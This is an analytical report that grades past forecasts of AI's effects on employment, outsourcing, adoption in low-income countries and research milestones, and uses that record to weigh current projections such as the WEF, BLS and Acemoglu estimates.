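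Slow adoption may give less protection to workers in outsourced jobs. A garment factory in Phnom Penh considers local wages when deciding whether to buy a sewing robot, but a call centre in Manila can lose work when its American clients buy chatbots. Its workers' protection therefore depends on how long those clients take to adopt the technology, which may not be long. The World Bank recognised the danger in 2016, when it described low- and middle-skilled call centre jobs as "of particular concern" because digital technology had created them and could now automate them.

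The ILO's researchers put 89% of salaried outsourcing workers in the Philippines at high risk of automation. In July 2016, HfS Research, a firm that advises companies on outsourcing, forecast that India's outsourcing industry would lose 640,000 low-skilled jobs to automation by 2021, and that the industry worldwide would shrink by 9%, or about 1.4 million jobs.

Nasscom, India's technology industry association, counted about 3.7 million workers in technology and outsourcing services in 2016 and about 4.5 million in 2021. This growth does not refute HfS's forecast of 640,000 losses, which counted only the jobs lost at one skill level. HfS also expected companies to hire more people for skilled work.

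The worldwide forecast is easier to test because it is a net figure. If 1.4 million is 9%, HfS was counting about 15.6 million workers in 2016. The Philippine industry grew from about 1.15 million to 1.44 million by 2021, so India and the Philippines together gained about 1.1 million. For the world total to fall by 1.4 million, the other countries would have had to lose 2.5 million of their 10.7 million workers, or nearly a quarter, in five years. HfS may have defined the industry differently from the two associations, but a fall of that size is very unlikely. The pandemic complicates the result because it pushed companies to buy more online services and increased demand for these workers.

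Worldwide employment in call centres has started to fall since ChatGPT came out at the end of 2022. Revelio Labs, a workforce data firm, reported in *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* (October 2026) that it was 5.3% below its December 2023 peak. The decline began in rich countries, which fits the order the World Bank expected.

The Philippine contact centre and business process industry is still growing, but its job growth roughly halved in 2025. Its association says firms added about 60,000 workers that year, as *The Straits Times* reported in November 2026. The association had reported about 120,000 new jobs in 2024.

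Both figures can be right. Revelio counts call centre workers everywhere, while the Philippine association also counts people who process insurance claims, keep accounts or write software. Call centre work could also be moving to the Philippines from richer countries as the worldwide total shrinks. But the industry association has an interest in reporting growth, and Revelio relies heavily on online professional profiles, which call centre workers in poorer countries may be less likely to keep up to date.

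The World Bank also expected that displaced workers without advanced skills would have to look for lower-skilled work such as cleaning, hospitality and personal care, and that competition for these jobs would push pay down. Revelio found that in the middle-income countries it studied, half of the call centre workers who moved on went to other jobs in customer service, sales or offices. They usually earned less, as the Bank had forecast, but stayed closer to their old occupation than it expected.

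These losses came seven or more years after the forecasts, and the call centre decline is still small. HfS was wrong about the size and timing of the fall, but outsourced office work now looks more vulnerable than sewing. The ILO's figures put nearly nine in ten workers in each industry at high risk. The Oxford ratings could not distinguish the two, because they describe the task and don't account for where the customer is.

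### Forecasts of who would gain from AI

The best-known forecasts of AI's effect on poor countries covered economic gains, but not how many people would use the technology. PwC expected AI to raise world output in 2030 by 14%, with gains of 26.1% in China and 14.5% in North America, but only 5.4% in Latin America and 5.6% in a group it called "Africa, Oceania and other Asian markets". That group includes both Ethiopia and Australia, so PwC published no figure that can be checked for low-income countries as a whole.

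In 2018 McKinsey grouped countries by how ready they were for AI and wrote that the leading countries, most of them rich, might gain an additional 20% to 25% in net economic benefits by 2030, and developing countries only about 5% to 15%. These figures are a scenario, which McKinsey presented as possible results of a simulation. Both firms' forecasts run to 2030, four years from now, and until then the regional figures are as hard to score as the world totals.

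Other claims had neither a number nor a date. Optimists expected "leapfrogging", in which a poor country skips an older technology for a newer one. The usual example is Kenya, where many people had no bank account when the M-Pesa mobile payment system started. M-Pesa reached 80% of households within four years, according to the World Bank. Optimists reasoned that if a phone could replace a bank branch, AI might do some of the work of the doctors, teachers and farm advisers that poor countries lacked.

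Pessimists expected the gap between rich and poor countries to widen. The World Bank, writing about digital technology in general, warned in 2016 that firms and whole economies could diverge further without rules to keep markets open. McKinsey made a similar argument about AI, reasoning that countries that adopted it early would have the capital and skilled workers to keep moving ahead.

Scoring either claim requires choosing a measure. "Leapfrogging" could mean that AI reaches poor countries sooner than earlier technologies did, that use there grows faster than in rich countries, or that poor countries catch up. The data support some of these readings much more strongly than others.

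### Who uses AI now

Microsoft, the World Bank, Anthropic and OpenAI have published estimates of AI use by country, and the main results for 2025 are below. Use has grown since, so these figures are better for comparing countries than for judging current use.

| Source | What it counts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Share of working-age people who used an AI tool, July to December 2025 | 24.7% in the Global North, 14.1% in the Global South |
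| World Bank | Share of internet users who used ChatGPT | High-income 24%, upper-middle 5.8%, lower-middle 4.7%, low-income 0.7% |
| Anthropic | Use of its Claude models, relative to working-age population | Countries with 1% higher income per person had about 0.7% higher use |
| OpenAI | Growth in ChatGPT users | More than four times as fast in the lowest-income countries as in the highest |

Microsoft's gap is the smallest, mostly because "Global South" covers countries from China and Brazil to Burundi. The company estimates AI use with data from its own products, then adjusts for phones and other devices that the data doesn't cover. The estimates depend most on that adjustment in countries where few people own a Windows computer.

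The World Bank estimates AI use from website visits and reports low-income countries separately. This method misses people who reach a chatbot through another service such as WhatsApp, and it can't detect when a family shares one phone. Counting only ChatGPT also understates AI use in countries such as China, where OpenAI doesn't offer it and people use local models. But China is an upper-middle-income country, so this can't explain the 0.7% figure for low-income countries.

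That number is a share of internet users, so it overstates use in the population as a whole. ITU's 2025 estimate is that 23% of people in low-income countries are online, which makes the share of the population about 0.16%, or one person in 600.

Anthropic's result gives a rule for how use changes with income. A country with one tenth of another's income per person would have about a fifth of its use:

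(1 ÷ 10)^0.7 ≈ 0.2

Claude is popular with programmers, and Anthropic doesn't offer it everywhere, so the index probably reflects AI use in software industries more than use by the public. It counts conversations rather than people, so someone in Malawi who asks a chatbot one question a month would add little to it.

OpenAI's growth figure for May 2025 is the strongest evidence for the optimists, but it doesn't show that poor countries are catching up. If use doubled from 1% to 2% in a poor country and rose by a quarter, from 24% to 30%, in a rich one, it would grow four times as fast in the poor country. The gap between them would still widen from 23 to 28 percentage points.

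Whether the gap in AI use between the Global North and the Global South grew during 2025 depends on how it is measured. Microsoft's figures show that use rose from 22.9% in the first half of the year to 24.7% in the second half in the North, and from 13.1% to 14.1% in the South. The gap grew from 9.8 to 10.6 percentage points, which Microsoft called a widening divide. But people in the North were about 1.75 times as likely to use AI in both periods, so the relative gap did not change.

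Researchers at the World Bank found that people in almost every economy were using generative AI within 16 months of ChatGPT's release, and that middle-income countries accounted for more than half of the traffic by March 2024. Low-income countries accounted for less than 1%, though about 8% of the world's people live in them. Forecasts that AI would reach poor countries with almost no delay, and that few people there would be using it two years later, would both have been right. Comin and Mestieri found the same pattern in older technologies, where shorter delays came with a wider gap in use.

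The comparison with M-Pesa explains part of the difference. M-Pesa worked by text message on the simple phones that Kenyans already had, and it replaced a network of bank branches that the country had never finished building. A chatbot usually needs a smartphone, mobile data and a language that the model handles well. Leapfrogging a technology is easiest when the new one doesn't depend on it, and AI depends heavily on the internet.

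The case for leapfrogging could get stronger. Models are getting cheaper and some now work by voice, so a farmer who can't read could ask one about a sick crop over an ordinary phone call. This kind of use wouldn't show up in website traffic, so the first evidence of it would probably come from household surveys.

For now, low internet access limits how many people in low-income countries can use AI. ITU's 2025 figure was that 23% of people in these countries were online. Even if all of them had used AI, that share would still have been slightly below the share of working-age people already using it in the Global North. ITU later revised its figure to 32%, which raises the limit but does not mean that more people use AI.

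## Which methods and sources came closest

Official employment projections came closest to what happened, followed by trend projections of internet use. Employer surveys and growth models did worse than their baselines. The table compares seven methods, with skill scores in brackets. A score above zero means the forecast beat its baseline.

| Method | Forecaster | Direction of error | Beat its baseline? | Uncertainty stated |
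|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts' judgement of what machines can do | Frey and Osborne | Far too high if read as job losses; too cautious about creative and social tasks | No, once routine work is taken into account | Probabilities, but of being automatable |
| Task-based exposure estimates | OECD researchers | Level can't be scored; order of jobs roughly right | Not tested | No probabilities |
| Employer surveys | World Economic Forum | Too high | No (−0.6) | A caution in words |
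| Adoption scenarios | McKinsey | Not due until 2030 | Too early to tell | A range of 10 to 800 million jobs, without probabilities |
| Growth models | Accenture, PwC | Too high so far | Accenture: no (−10). PwC: not due | PwC varied some of its assumptions |
| Trend projections | ITU, Alliance for Affordable Internet | Internet use too low; mobile coverage too high | Use: yes against "no change" (0.37 to 0.79), but not against the past trend in the LDCs. Coverage: no (−0.4) | No probabilities |
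| Official employment projections | BLS | Labour force almost exact; job growth to 2024 too low | Yes (0.07 to 0.97) | No probabilities |

The BLS's lead is smaller than it looks. Its score of 0.97 was for forecasting the size of the US labour force in 2000, and almost all of those workers were already alive when it made the forecast. Two errors also happened to cancel out. The BLS scored only between 0.07 and 0.20 on which occupations would grow or shrink, the question that the AI forecasters cared about.

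Gartner has no row because it published no method.

None of these organisations gave a probability for an outcome that we can now check, so we can't tell whether they were well calibrated. The forecasts we can check for calibration came from a group of AI researchers.

### The researchers who gave probabilities

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports a May and June 2016 survey of researchers who had published at two leading machine learning conferences in 2015. Of the 1,634 researchers contacted, 352 replied. They were roughly similar in seniority and country to those who didn't.

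The survey covered 32 milestones, such as folding laundry and writing a bestseller, with at least 24 people answering for each. Some gave the years by which a milestone had a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible. Others gave its chance of being feasible within a fixed number of years. Grace and her colleagues averaged the two sets of answers. A task counted as feasible if one of the best-funded labs could do it within a year if it chose to, so the forecasts cover what machines can do but not whether anyone would use them.

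The table shows ten of the dates, including one for truck driving, an occupation the survey asked about separately. The February 2023 verdicts come from Levermore (2023), a Rethink Priorities researcher who graded all 32 milestones. The later verdicts are based on what AI systems can do now.

| Milestone | Even chance by | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Beat the best humans at Angry Birds | 2019 | Not met by February 2023 |
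| Win the World Series of Poker | 2020 | Met by February 2023 |
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop worker | 2022 | Not met by February 2023 |
| Answer simple factual questions better than an expert with internet access | 2023 | Met by February 2023 |
| Translate as well as a fluent amateur | 2024 | Not met by February 2023, but chatbots do it now |
| Write simple Python programs | 2024 | Met by February 2023 |
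| Write a high-school history essay that earns high grades | 2026 | Not met by February 2023, but chatbots do it now |
| Drive a truck | 2027 | Not due |
| Match the best entrants in the Putnam maths contest | 2050 | Met about 25 years early |
| Routinely prove new theorems worth publishing in top journals | 2059 | Largely met by 2026 |

The researchers' forecasts were furthest off on mathematics. In September 2026, AI seems to have solved a Millennium Prize problem, one of a few famous problems with a $1 million reward each (Todd, 2026, *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*). That result could take several years to validate formally, but by October AI had also solved hundreds of other important open problems. The 2059 milestone also required the machine to come up with the theorems itself, so a strict judge might not count it as fully met.

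The researchers' forecasts had done well up to 2023. Levermore estimated that the researchers had expected about nine of the 32 milestones to be feasible by then, and judged that ten were. Their Brier score was 0.21, against 0.25 for answering 50% every time (lower is better). The score got worse when Levermore multiplied or divided all the forecast times by 1.5, so the overall pace they forecast was about right.

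The researchers were less good at predicting which milestones would come first. Giving every milestone the same 28% chance, their own average, would have scored 0.22, almost as good as their actual forecasts. Levermore shuffled the forecasts among the milestones at random once and got 0.31. The average over all possible shuffles is 0.27, so the researchers knew something about the order, but not much.

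The data also allow a rough check of calibration. The researchers gave eight milestones at least an even chance of being feasible by early 2023. Their probabilities implied that about five of the eight would be, and four were. They gave the other 24 lower chances, which implied about four successes, and there were six. Both errors were small and in the direction of overconfidence. The four failures among the eight were three computer games and folding laundry, and the six surprises were in language, speech, video and code.

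These forecasts are the closest to calibrated of any from 2016 to 2018, but the evidence for this is thin. Improvements in language models brought several milestones within reach together, so the 32 milestones amount to far fewer than 32 independent tests. Levermore's grading also involved judgement, and the number of milestones counted as met ranged from 7 to 15.

The survey's forecasts put 20 of the 32 milestones at mid-2026 or earlier. On the version of the question that Levermore used, the researchers' probabilities imply that about 14 of these 20 would be feasible by now. At least ten are feasible, namely the eight Levermore had already counted, plus translation and the essay. Whether several others count as feasible, such as assembling any LEGO set or handling telephone banking as well as a person, depends on how strict the judge is.

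### Answers that changed with the question

The researchers gave different answers to equivalent questions. Their median estimate was that AI would have an even chance of writing a top-forty song within ten years, but when asked how likely this was to happen within ten years, their median answer was 27.5%. If both answers describe the same belief, at most one can be well calibrated.

The wording mattered even more for forecasts about all human work. Grace and colleagues asked most respondents when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and the combined forecast gave an even chance within 45 years. They asked the others when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply, and the combined forecast gave an even chance within 122 years. An occupation is made up of tasks, so the second date should not be later than the first.

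The experts also disagreed with each other. Researchers who took their first degree in Asia expected machines to do every task within 30 years, while those who took theirs in North America expected it within 74. Seniority and number of citations made no clear difference. Harford (2026), in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, describes a similar disagreement in the 1980s, when Philip Tetlock noticed that highly respected analysts held contradictory views of how the Cold War was going. Tetlock later found that political experts predicted worse than crude statistical extrapolation.

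Some of the precision in the headline dates comes from the analysis. Each respondent gave only three points, and the survey team fitted a smooth curve to each person's points and then combined the curves. In *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, Adamczewski (2024) explains that both steps require choices that affect the result.

### How the later surveys moved

The same team repeated the survey with 738 researchers in 2022, 2,778 in 2023 and 1,580 in 2024. Researchers gave machines an even chance of doing every task by 2061 in the 2016 survey and by 2060 in the 2022 survey. Grace, Sandkühler and Stewart reported that in the 2023 survey this date moved up to 2047, and the date for automating every occupation moved from 2164 to 2116. ChatGPT came out between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. The researchers seem to have been reacting to progress they had already seen, since a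 forecast that anticipated it would have moved earlier.

Truck driving was the only item whose forecast date moved noticeably later in the 2023 survey, according to *Thousand Authors*, a set of lecture slides about it. This fits Levermore's grading, in which physical tasks came later than forecast and language tasks came earlier.

The update did little to improve forecasts about mathematics. In the 2024 survey, the median researcher thought AI would not solve an important unsolved maths problem until about 2054, but AI solved one in less than two years.

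### Recent forecasts that were too low

The most quoted forecasts of 2016 to 2018 expected too much too soon, whereas most AI forecasts made since 2021 have underestimated how much would change and how quickly.

In October 2026, Todd, who writes about AI and forecasts it on an expert panel, reviewed 18 months of predictions. He concluded that the general public and superforecasters (people with the best record of predicting world events) had underestimated AI the most. AI experts had also underestimated it, but by less, and only the heads of AI companies had been slightly too optimistic. Some of his examples are below. Todd's own forecasts for the two tests were higher than most people's.

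| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a test of hard maths problems | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Combined yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Longest task that AI completes 80% of the time, in hours of human work | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
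| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | 4% by the end of 2025 (most forecasters) | 5.7% |

Todd was grading himself and picked the examples, but a larger and more systematic test supports the same conclusion. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament where 169 superforecasters and subject experts answered 172 questions, 38 of which had known answers by 2025. AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, in July 2025. Superforecasters had given that a 2.3% chance and AI experts 8.6%. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that, across this result and three other AI tests, superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average chance of 9.7% and experts 24.6%.

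Even for a well-calibrated forecaster, events given a 10% chance sometimes happen, but four out of four would be very unlikely if the events were independent. These weren't, because the same improvements in language models raised all four scores. The result is therefore weaker evidence of bad calibration than four independent misses would be, but it's still a bad result.

The same group was too optimistic about climate technology. Experts expected machines to capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year from the air by 2024, superforecasters expected 0.32 million, and the real figure was 0.01 million. They also expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to be much cheaper than it was. So the people who underestimated AI were not generally cautious about technology.

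It is less clear that AI experts beat good general forecasters. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes forecasting contests on AI tests in 2021 and 2023 in which everyone underestimated progress, the experts more than the forecasters. Underestimation is the only result common to all these comparisons.

The claim that company leaders were nearly right is also open to dispute. Todd's rule is that whatever they said would happen in six months took six to 18 months. But *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), from the unsigned website AI Forecast Ledger, counts only one success among five well-known public forecasts whose dates have passed. It marks as missed the forecasts that AI would write 90% of code and that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025. The website counts a forecast that comes true a year late as a failure, whereas Todd's rule would treat it as nearly right. The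 five forecasts were also chosen for their prominence, so they are weak evidence about the average forecast.

Even a deliberately aggressive scenario has held up fairly well. *AI 2027*, published in 2025, described AI taking over its own research within about two years. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026), written by two of the scenario's authors, found that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the predicted pace, an estimate they later raised to 75%. Revenue ran ahead of the scenario, which had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year by September 2026, while Anthropic was earning about $65 billion.

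### Explanations for the pattern

Many of the errors of 2016 to 2018 came from assuming that employers would automate whatever machines could do. That explains why newspapers misread the 47% figure and why Cambodia's garment factories were expected to empty. It doesn't explain the World Economic Forum's error, because the executives it surveyed were forecasting what their own companies would adopt, and they still expected more than twice the increase they later reported.

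It also can't fully explain why recent forecasts were too low. Forecasters underestimated AI's test scores, which measure what it can do, but they also underestimated its revenue and the share of work done with it, which measure adoption. They were better at predicting economic effects. Most expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and Todd writes that there hasn't been one. The older forecasts went wrong mainly in predicting how much the use of machines would reduce jobs or raise output, and most recent forecasters haven't repeated that mistake.

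Consultancies have an obvious incentive to publish large numbers, because they sell advice about the changes they predict. PwC's headline "will" fits. The evidence on the forecasts themselves is mixed:

- Gartner sells advice, but the net change it forecast for 2020 was tiny.
- University researchers and UN agencies with nothing to sell produced some of the largest percentages.
- Cisco, which sells network equipment, forecast too few internet users.
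- The heads of AI companies have more to gain from hype than almost anyone, and in Todd's review they were closest.

Incentives better explain which numbers became famous. McKinsey and the World Bank each published a low estimate and a high one, and people quoted the high one.

Across methods, how far ahead a forecast looked explains little of its accuracy. The BLS was almost exactly right about the labour force eleven years ahead, while Todd's August 2025 forecast for FrontierMath was too low before the end of that year. Shorter-range forecasts should still be more accurate, and they were in one clean comparison, where ITU's later forecast of internet use in the LDCs was much closer than its earlier one.

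The best-supported explanation is that some quantities, such as internet use and the size of the labour force, change smoothly. In the tournament, too, simple rules did well on slow-moving questions, among others. Similarly, Brundage (2018) reported in *Review of my 2017 Forecasts* that his own AI predictions, which had a Brier score of 0.22, were most accurate where he could extrapolate numbers. They were less accurate where he relied on a few bullish experts or on how fashionable a field seemed.

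However, whether a trend looks smooth depends on the scale. ITU's straight line worked for internet use but failed for mobile coverage, which was nearer its ceiling. Todd made the opposite mistake with test scores. He treated a rise from 2% to 4% as small, though it is as big a step as a rise from 10% to 20% on a curve that grows at a steady rate. In early 2025 he also didn't know whether a recent speed-up would last, and forecast a path halfway between the old and new trends. The new trend continued, but a forecaster can't tell from trend projection alone which of two trends to extend.

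### How few independent cases there are

The dozens of forecasts in the table of methods rest on only about seven separate pieces of evidence. The Oxford workshop's 70 labels fed into the estimates of the World Bank, the ILO and the OECD's researchers, and into parts of Accenture's and PwC's models. The World Economic Forum repeated one survey, and ITU supplied most of the internet forecasts. The other four sources are the BLS, McKinsey, Gartner and the survey of AI researchers. The pandemic also affected most of the outcomes at once, and the recent speed-up in AI affected Todd's examples together, so they are close to being one case.

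The trend projections were about internet use and the employer surveys were about work, so the difference in their scores could come from the method or from the difficulty of the question. ITU offers one of the few clean tests, because it used the same method for internet use and mobile coverage. It scored very differently on the two, which suggests that the choice of question matters at least as much as the method.

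Research on forecasting in general has larger samples. In the tournament, according to the Forecasting Research Institute, individual superforecasters and experts did far better than educated members of the public, but they failed to beat two simple rules, "no change" and "the current trend continues". Taking the median of everyone's answers improved accuracy by about as much as moving from the middle of the field to the top sixth. There was still only weak evidence that the median beat "no change", and none that it beat the trend.

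Part of the reason was that many of the questions asked about unlikely events, which then didn't happen. Predicting "no change" works well for a question like whether there will be a nuclear war next year, but poorly for next year's AI test scores.

Long-range forecasts are harder to judge, since few were precise enough to score, as Open Philanthropy's examples showed. So far, accuracy about the near future hasn't helped identify whose long-range forecasts to trust. In the tournament, people's accuracy on short-run questions had almost no correlation with their views on long-run risks. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* similarly reports that people who expected human-level machines by 2030 predicted 2025's progress about as well as people who expected them later.

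Levermore looked for evidence on whether accurate short-term forecasters are also accurate over long periods, and found none either way. The next batch of tournament questions can be scored in 2030, also the target year of McKinsey's job scenarios and PwC's growth forecast.

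## Applying the record to current projections of AI's impact

Most of the well-known projections published since ChatGPT came out in November 2022 run to 2030 or beyond, so nobody can score them yet. The record of the older forecasts still helps a reader decide how far to trust the new ones. The procedure has five steps:

1. Classify the number as a forecast, target, scenario or exposure estimate, and note whether it is gross or net.
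2. Find out how earlier numbers made by the same method turned out.
3. Compare it with a baseline, such as no change or the past trend.
4. Move the date or the size by about as much as the earlier numbers missed.
5. Write down, with a date, what result would show the adjusted number to be wrong.

The fourth step is the weakest because each method's record covers only a few cases. The adjusted number is a rough correction, so it needs its own test.

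### The employer survey: 92 million jobs lost by 2030

In *The Future of Jobs Report 2025*, the WEF forecast that 92 million jobs would disappear by 2030 and 170 million new ones would appear, a net gain of 78 million. The forecast covers everything that employers expected to change their workforces, including ageing populations, trade disputes and the move to cleaner energy. Employers attributed only about 9 million of the losses and 11 million of the gains to AI and information processing.

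The WEF surveyed about 1,000 employers with a combined 14 million workers and applied their answers to 1.2 billion formal jobs. Each job in the survey therefore represents about 86 in the headline projection, compared with 76 in 2018.

Most of the net gain looks like ordinary growth in employment, as it did in 2018. A gain of 78 million jobs on a base of 1.2 billion is 6.5% over five years, or about 1.3% a year, which is close to the growth rate of world employment in the 2010s. The net figure has also changed sign three times in five editions, so the latest positive figure is weak evidence that jobs will grow.

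For the gross losses, the closest guide is how employers did when they forecast automation at their own companies. They expected machines' share of work to rise by 13 points, and it rose by 5. The same ratio would cut 92 million to about 35 million:

92 × 5 ÷ 13 ≈ 35

Alternatively, a reader could keep the 92 million figure and move the date to about 2035, since employers later pushed their automation forecast back by five years. Both corrections are based on a single test, which covered tasks rather than jobs and used a survey whose sample had changed.

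A forecast of 35 million displaced jobs will be as hard to check as one of 92 million, so the test should use tasks again. In 2025, employers said that people did 47% of tasks mainly alone, and they expected that share to fall to about a third by 2030. If they have overestimated the change as much as before, the share will fall by about 5 points instead of 14, to 42%. If the share in the 2030 survey is near a third, discounting the forecast will have been a mistake.

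### Exposure estimates: 40%, 25% or 3%

The International Monetary Fund (IMF) classed 40% of the world's jobs as exposed to AI in 2024. According to *AI is breaking the career ladder. We need a career lattice* (Greathouse, 2026), the ILO found in 2025 that one in four workers was in an occupation with some exposure to generative AI, and concluded that AI was more likely to transform jobs than replace them. Only about 3% of jobs were in the ILO's highest exposure category. The estimates range from 3% to 40% largely because definitions of "exposed" differ.

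None of these numbers has a date, so the fourth step doesn't apply. Multiplying 40% by a discount would turn an exposure estimate into a forecast that the IMF never made. Past exposure estimates ranked occupations in roughly the right order, but they added little to the older list of routine jobs. It therefore makes sense to use the new estimates as rankings and to check whether they improve on that list.

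The newest ranking, the US Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Artificial Intelligence (AI) exposure categories* (August 2026), combines five earlier measures. Three rate what AI could do in theory, and two use records of what people ask Anthropic's Claude and Microsoft's Copilot to do. The Bureau ranked 831 occupations on each measure, took the median rank for each type of measure, and sorted the occupations into four groups from "low" to "very high".

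The grouping is relative, so some occupations would rank "very high" even if AI could do very little. It also doesn't show whether employment will rise or fall. TechInformed, a technology news site, counts 206 occupations in the top group, including customer service representatives and web developers. The BLS expects customer service jobs to fall by about 5% over the next decade and web developer jobs to grow by about 4%.

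The BLS warns that the categories are not forecasts of job growth or decline, and notes that the three theoretical measures are based on AI as it was in mid-2023 or earlier. The date matters more than the warning, because readers can disregard misuse of the categories but can't correct for three years of missing progress.

### Growth forecasts: 7% or 0.7%

In 2023 the investment bank Goldman Sachs estimated that generative AI could raise world output by 7% over ten years and annual US productivity growth by about 1.5 percentage points. In *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), the economist Daron Acemoglu expected a far smaller effect, with AI raising US total factor productivity by no more than 0.66% over ten years.

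Acemoglu multiplies the share of work exposed to AI by the fraction of that work that firms could profitably automate within ten years, and by the cost saved on each automated task.

19.9% × 23% × 14.4% ≈ 0.66%

Accenture's and PwC's growth models have been too high or too early so far, which is a reason to doubt Goldman Sachs's date. But Acemoglu's inputs depend on what AI could do around 2023, and forecasts that assumed limits on AI's abilities have usually been too low. If firms could profitably automate 80% of the exposed tasks instead of 23%, his formula would give 2.3%. Doubling the savings as well would give 4.6%.

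Goldman Sachs's estimate covers the ten years after AI adoption becomes widespread, but the bank didn't say when that would be. Anyone who wants to test the estimate should choose a starting point now, such as the first year in which half of EU firms use AI. If adoption keeps growing at the recent pace in Eurostat's surveys, that would be around 2030. For the estimate to be right, US output per hour would then have to grow by about 3% a year through the 2030s, 1.5 points faster than in the 2010s.

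Acemoglu's forecast of a 0.66% productivity gain over ten years amounts to less than 0.07 points a year. Productivity statistics can't distinguish that from zero, since a single revision in 2026 moved the average by 0.2 points. They could still show that the forecast is too low, because five years of productivity growth at 3% or more, spread beyond the industries that build data centres, would be very hard to reconcile with it.

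### The official US projections

The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employment Projections* (2026), released in August, put US employment at 176.2 million in 2035, up 3.5% from 170.3 million in 2025. The BLS describes its figures as "not intended to be a forecast", which makes them a scenario. Two of its assumptions matter for AI:

- The economy will be at full employment in 2035, as in earlier editions, so the projections can't show AI leaving large numbers of people without work.
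- Technology will advance at its historical pace. If AI made every industry more productive by the same amount, the BLS's method would raise output and leave employment unchanged. The BLS has no data on which industries would gain more than others.

The table compares the Bureau of Labor Statistics' latest projections with its projections for 2022 to 2032, showing how the agency's view has changed since ChatGPT's release.

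| Occupational group | 2022 to 2032 | 2025 to 2035 |
|---|---|---|
| All jobs | +2.8% | +3.5% |
| Computer and mathematical | +15.2% | +7.3% |
| Production | −3.2% | −0.4% |
| Sales | −2.6% | −1.4% |
| Office and administrative support | −6.2% | −4.0% |

The BLS has halved its forecast for computer jobs, but it now expects smaller losses in office work and sales, two fields where AI tools have spread. The new figures may be smaller partly because some of the expected losses had already happened by 2025, the new starting point.

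In *Incorporating AI impacts in BLS employment projections* (2025), Machovec, Rieley and Rolen explain that the Bureau of Labor Statistics adjusts its models for a new technology only when the evidence about jobs is clear. They expected employment of insurance claims adjusters to fall by 4.4% from 2023 to 2033, because software can now estimate damage from drone photographs. They expected employment of software developers to grow by 17.9%, because cheaper software would increase demand for it.

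Machovec and her colleagues describe two earlier decisions of this kind. In the 2010s the BLS did not factor in self-driving trucks, and the number of heavy truck drivers rose from 1.7 million in 2012 to more than 2.2 million in 2023. In 2004 it did factor in digital cameras, and forecast that photograph processing jobs would fall by 23.6% in ten years. They fell by 67%, from 86,300 to 28,800.

The photograph example suggests that when the BLS expects a decline because a technology is already replacing workers, the actual fall may be several times larger. This also happened with telemarketers and programmers in the decade to 2018. It doesn't apply to every forecast decline, since the number of labourers was expected to fall over that decade but grew.

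Forecasts for single occupations need wider margins of error than those for large groups. The BLS's 2008 to 2018 projections for often-cited occupations were off by an average of 14.7 percentage points, so the nine-point gap between its current projections for web developers and customer service representatives could easily close or reverse.

If office support employment fell steadily to the projected −4.0%, it would be down about 2% by 2030. A fall of 6% or more by then would suggest that the BLS has repeated its photograph error on a group that employs far more people.

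### Whether the old record still applies

The main objection to all these adjustments is that the technology has changed. Forecasters who overestimated job losses in 2016 were writing about machines that could not hold a conversation. AI's score on one test of software engineering rose from 4.4% in 2023 to 71.7% in 2024, and progress since then has exceeded most forecasts, according to Todd's review. The BLS says its methods are unlikely to give reasonable results if technology advances much faster than in the past.

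Evidence from the job market now supports part of this objection. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, used monthly records from ADP, a payroll company, covering 3.5 to 5 million US workers. They divided occupations into five groups by exposure to AI and followed employment from November 2022 to June 2026. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10% in the other three. The young workers in exposed jobs were therefore 19% below where they would have been if they had kept pace:

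1 − 0.89 ÷ 1.10 ≈ 0.19

Older workers showed no comparable gap. The shortfall among young workers came from employers hiring fewer people, since workers left or lost AI-exposed jobs no more often than other jobs. It was largest in occupations where people mostly use AI to complete tasks for them, while employment was flat or rising in those where people mostly use it as an aid.

On the current calculation, the gap widened from 15% in July 2025 to 19% in June 2026, a smaller increase than a comparison of the successive headline figures would show. Earlier versions of the study reported 13% and then 16%, but they used a different calculation that removed changes affecting a whole firm.

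Other US data show a similar pattern. *Graduating into Disruption* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, reports that employment fell by 5 percentage points and earnings by 13% among new graduates from the most exposed college subjects, partly because they moved into lower-paying industries. According to a policy brief from SIEPR, Stanford's economic policy institute, other researchers found similar effects on young workers' hiring in the United States and the United Kingdom.

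#### How much of the gap is due to AI

Exposed occupations also differ from others in ways besides exposure. Brynjolfsson and his colleagues tested several of these differences by comparing the most exposed fifth of occupations with the least exposed fifth. The table shows the gap in employment growth for 22- to 25-year-olds, in percentage points, using two sets of firms.

| Differences allowed for | Firms followed since 2018 | Firms followed since 2021 |
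|---|---|---|
| None | −17.9 | −19.3 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 | −17.4 |
| Working from home | −15.2 | −18.5 |
| Share of college graduates | −9.1 | −5.9 |
| All three | −8.0 | −5.1 |

Controlling for education removes at least half the gap, and with all three factors included, the rest could be chance. Coelli and Borland found much the same for the Oxford ratings when they controlled for routine work. But here AI may have its effect through education, because chatbots are good at the written, teachable knowledge that new graduates bring. If so, controlling for education hides part of AI's effect.

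Iscenko and Millet (2026) called the AI explanation flawed. Brynjolfsson and his colleagues acknowledge one problem with it, that exposed occupations were already diverging from the rest before ChatGPT, particularly during the pandemic. They answer that these occupations had returned to roughly their pre-pandemic position by November 2022, and that the gap kept growing long after interest rates peaked. In *No Widespread Displacement* (2026), Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen add that the gap is smaller in national surveys than in the payroll data.

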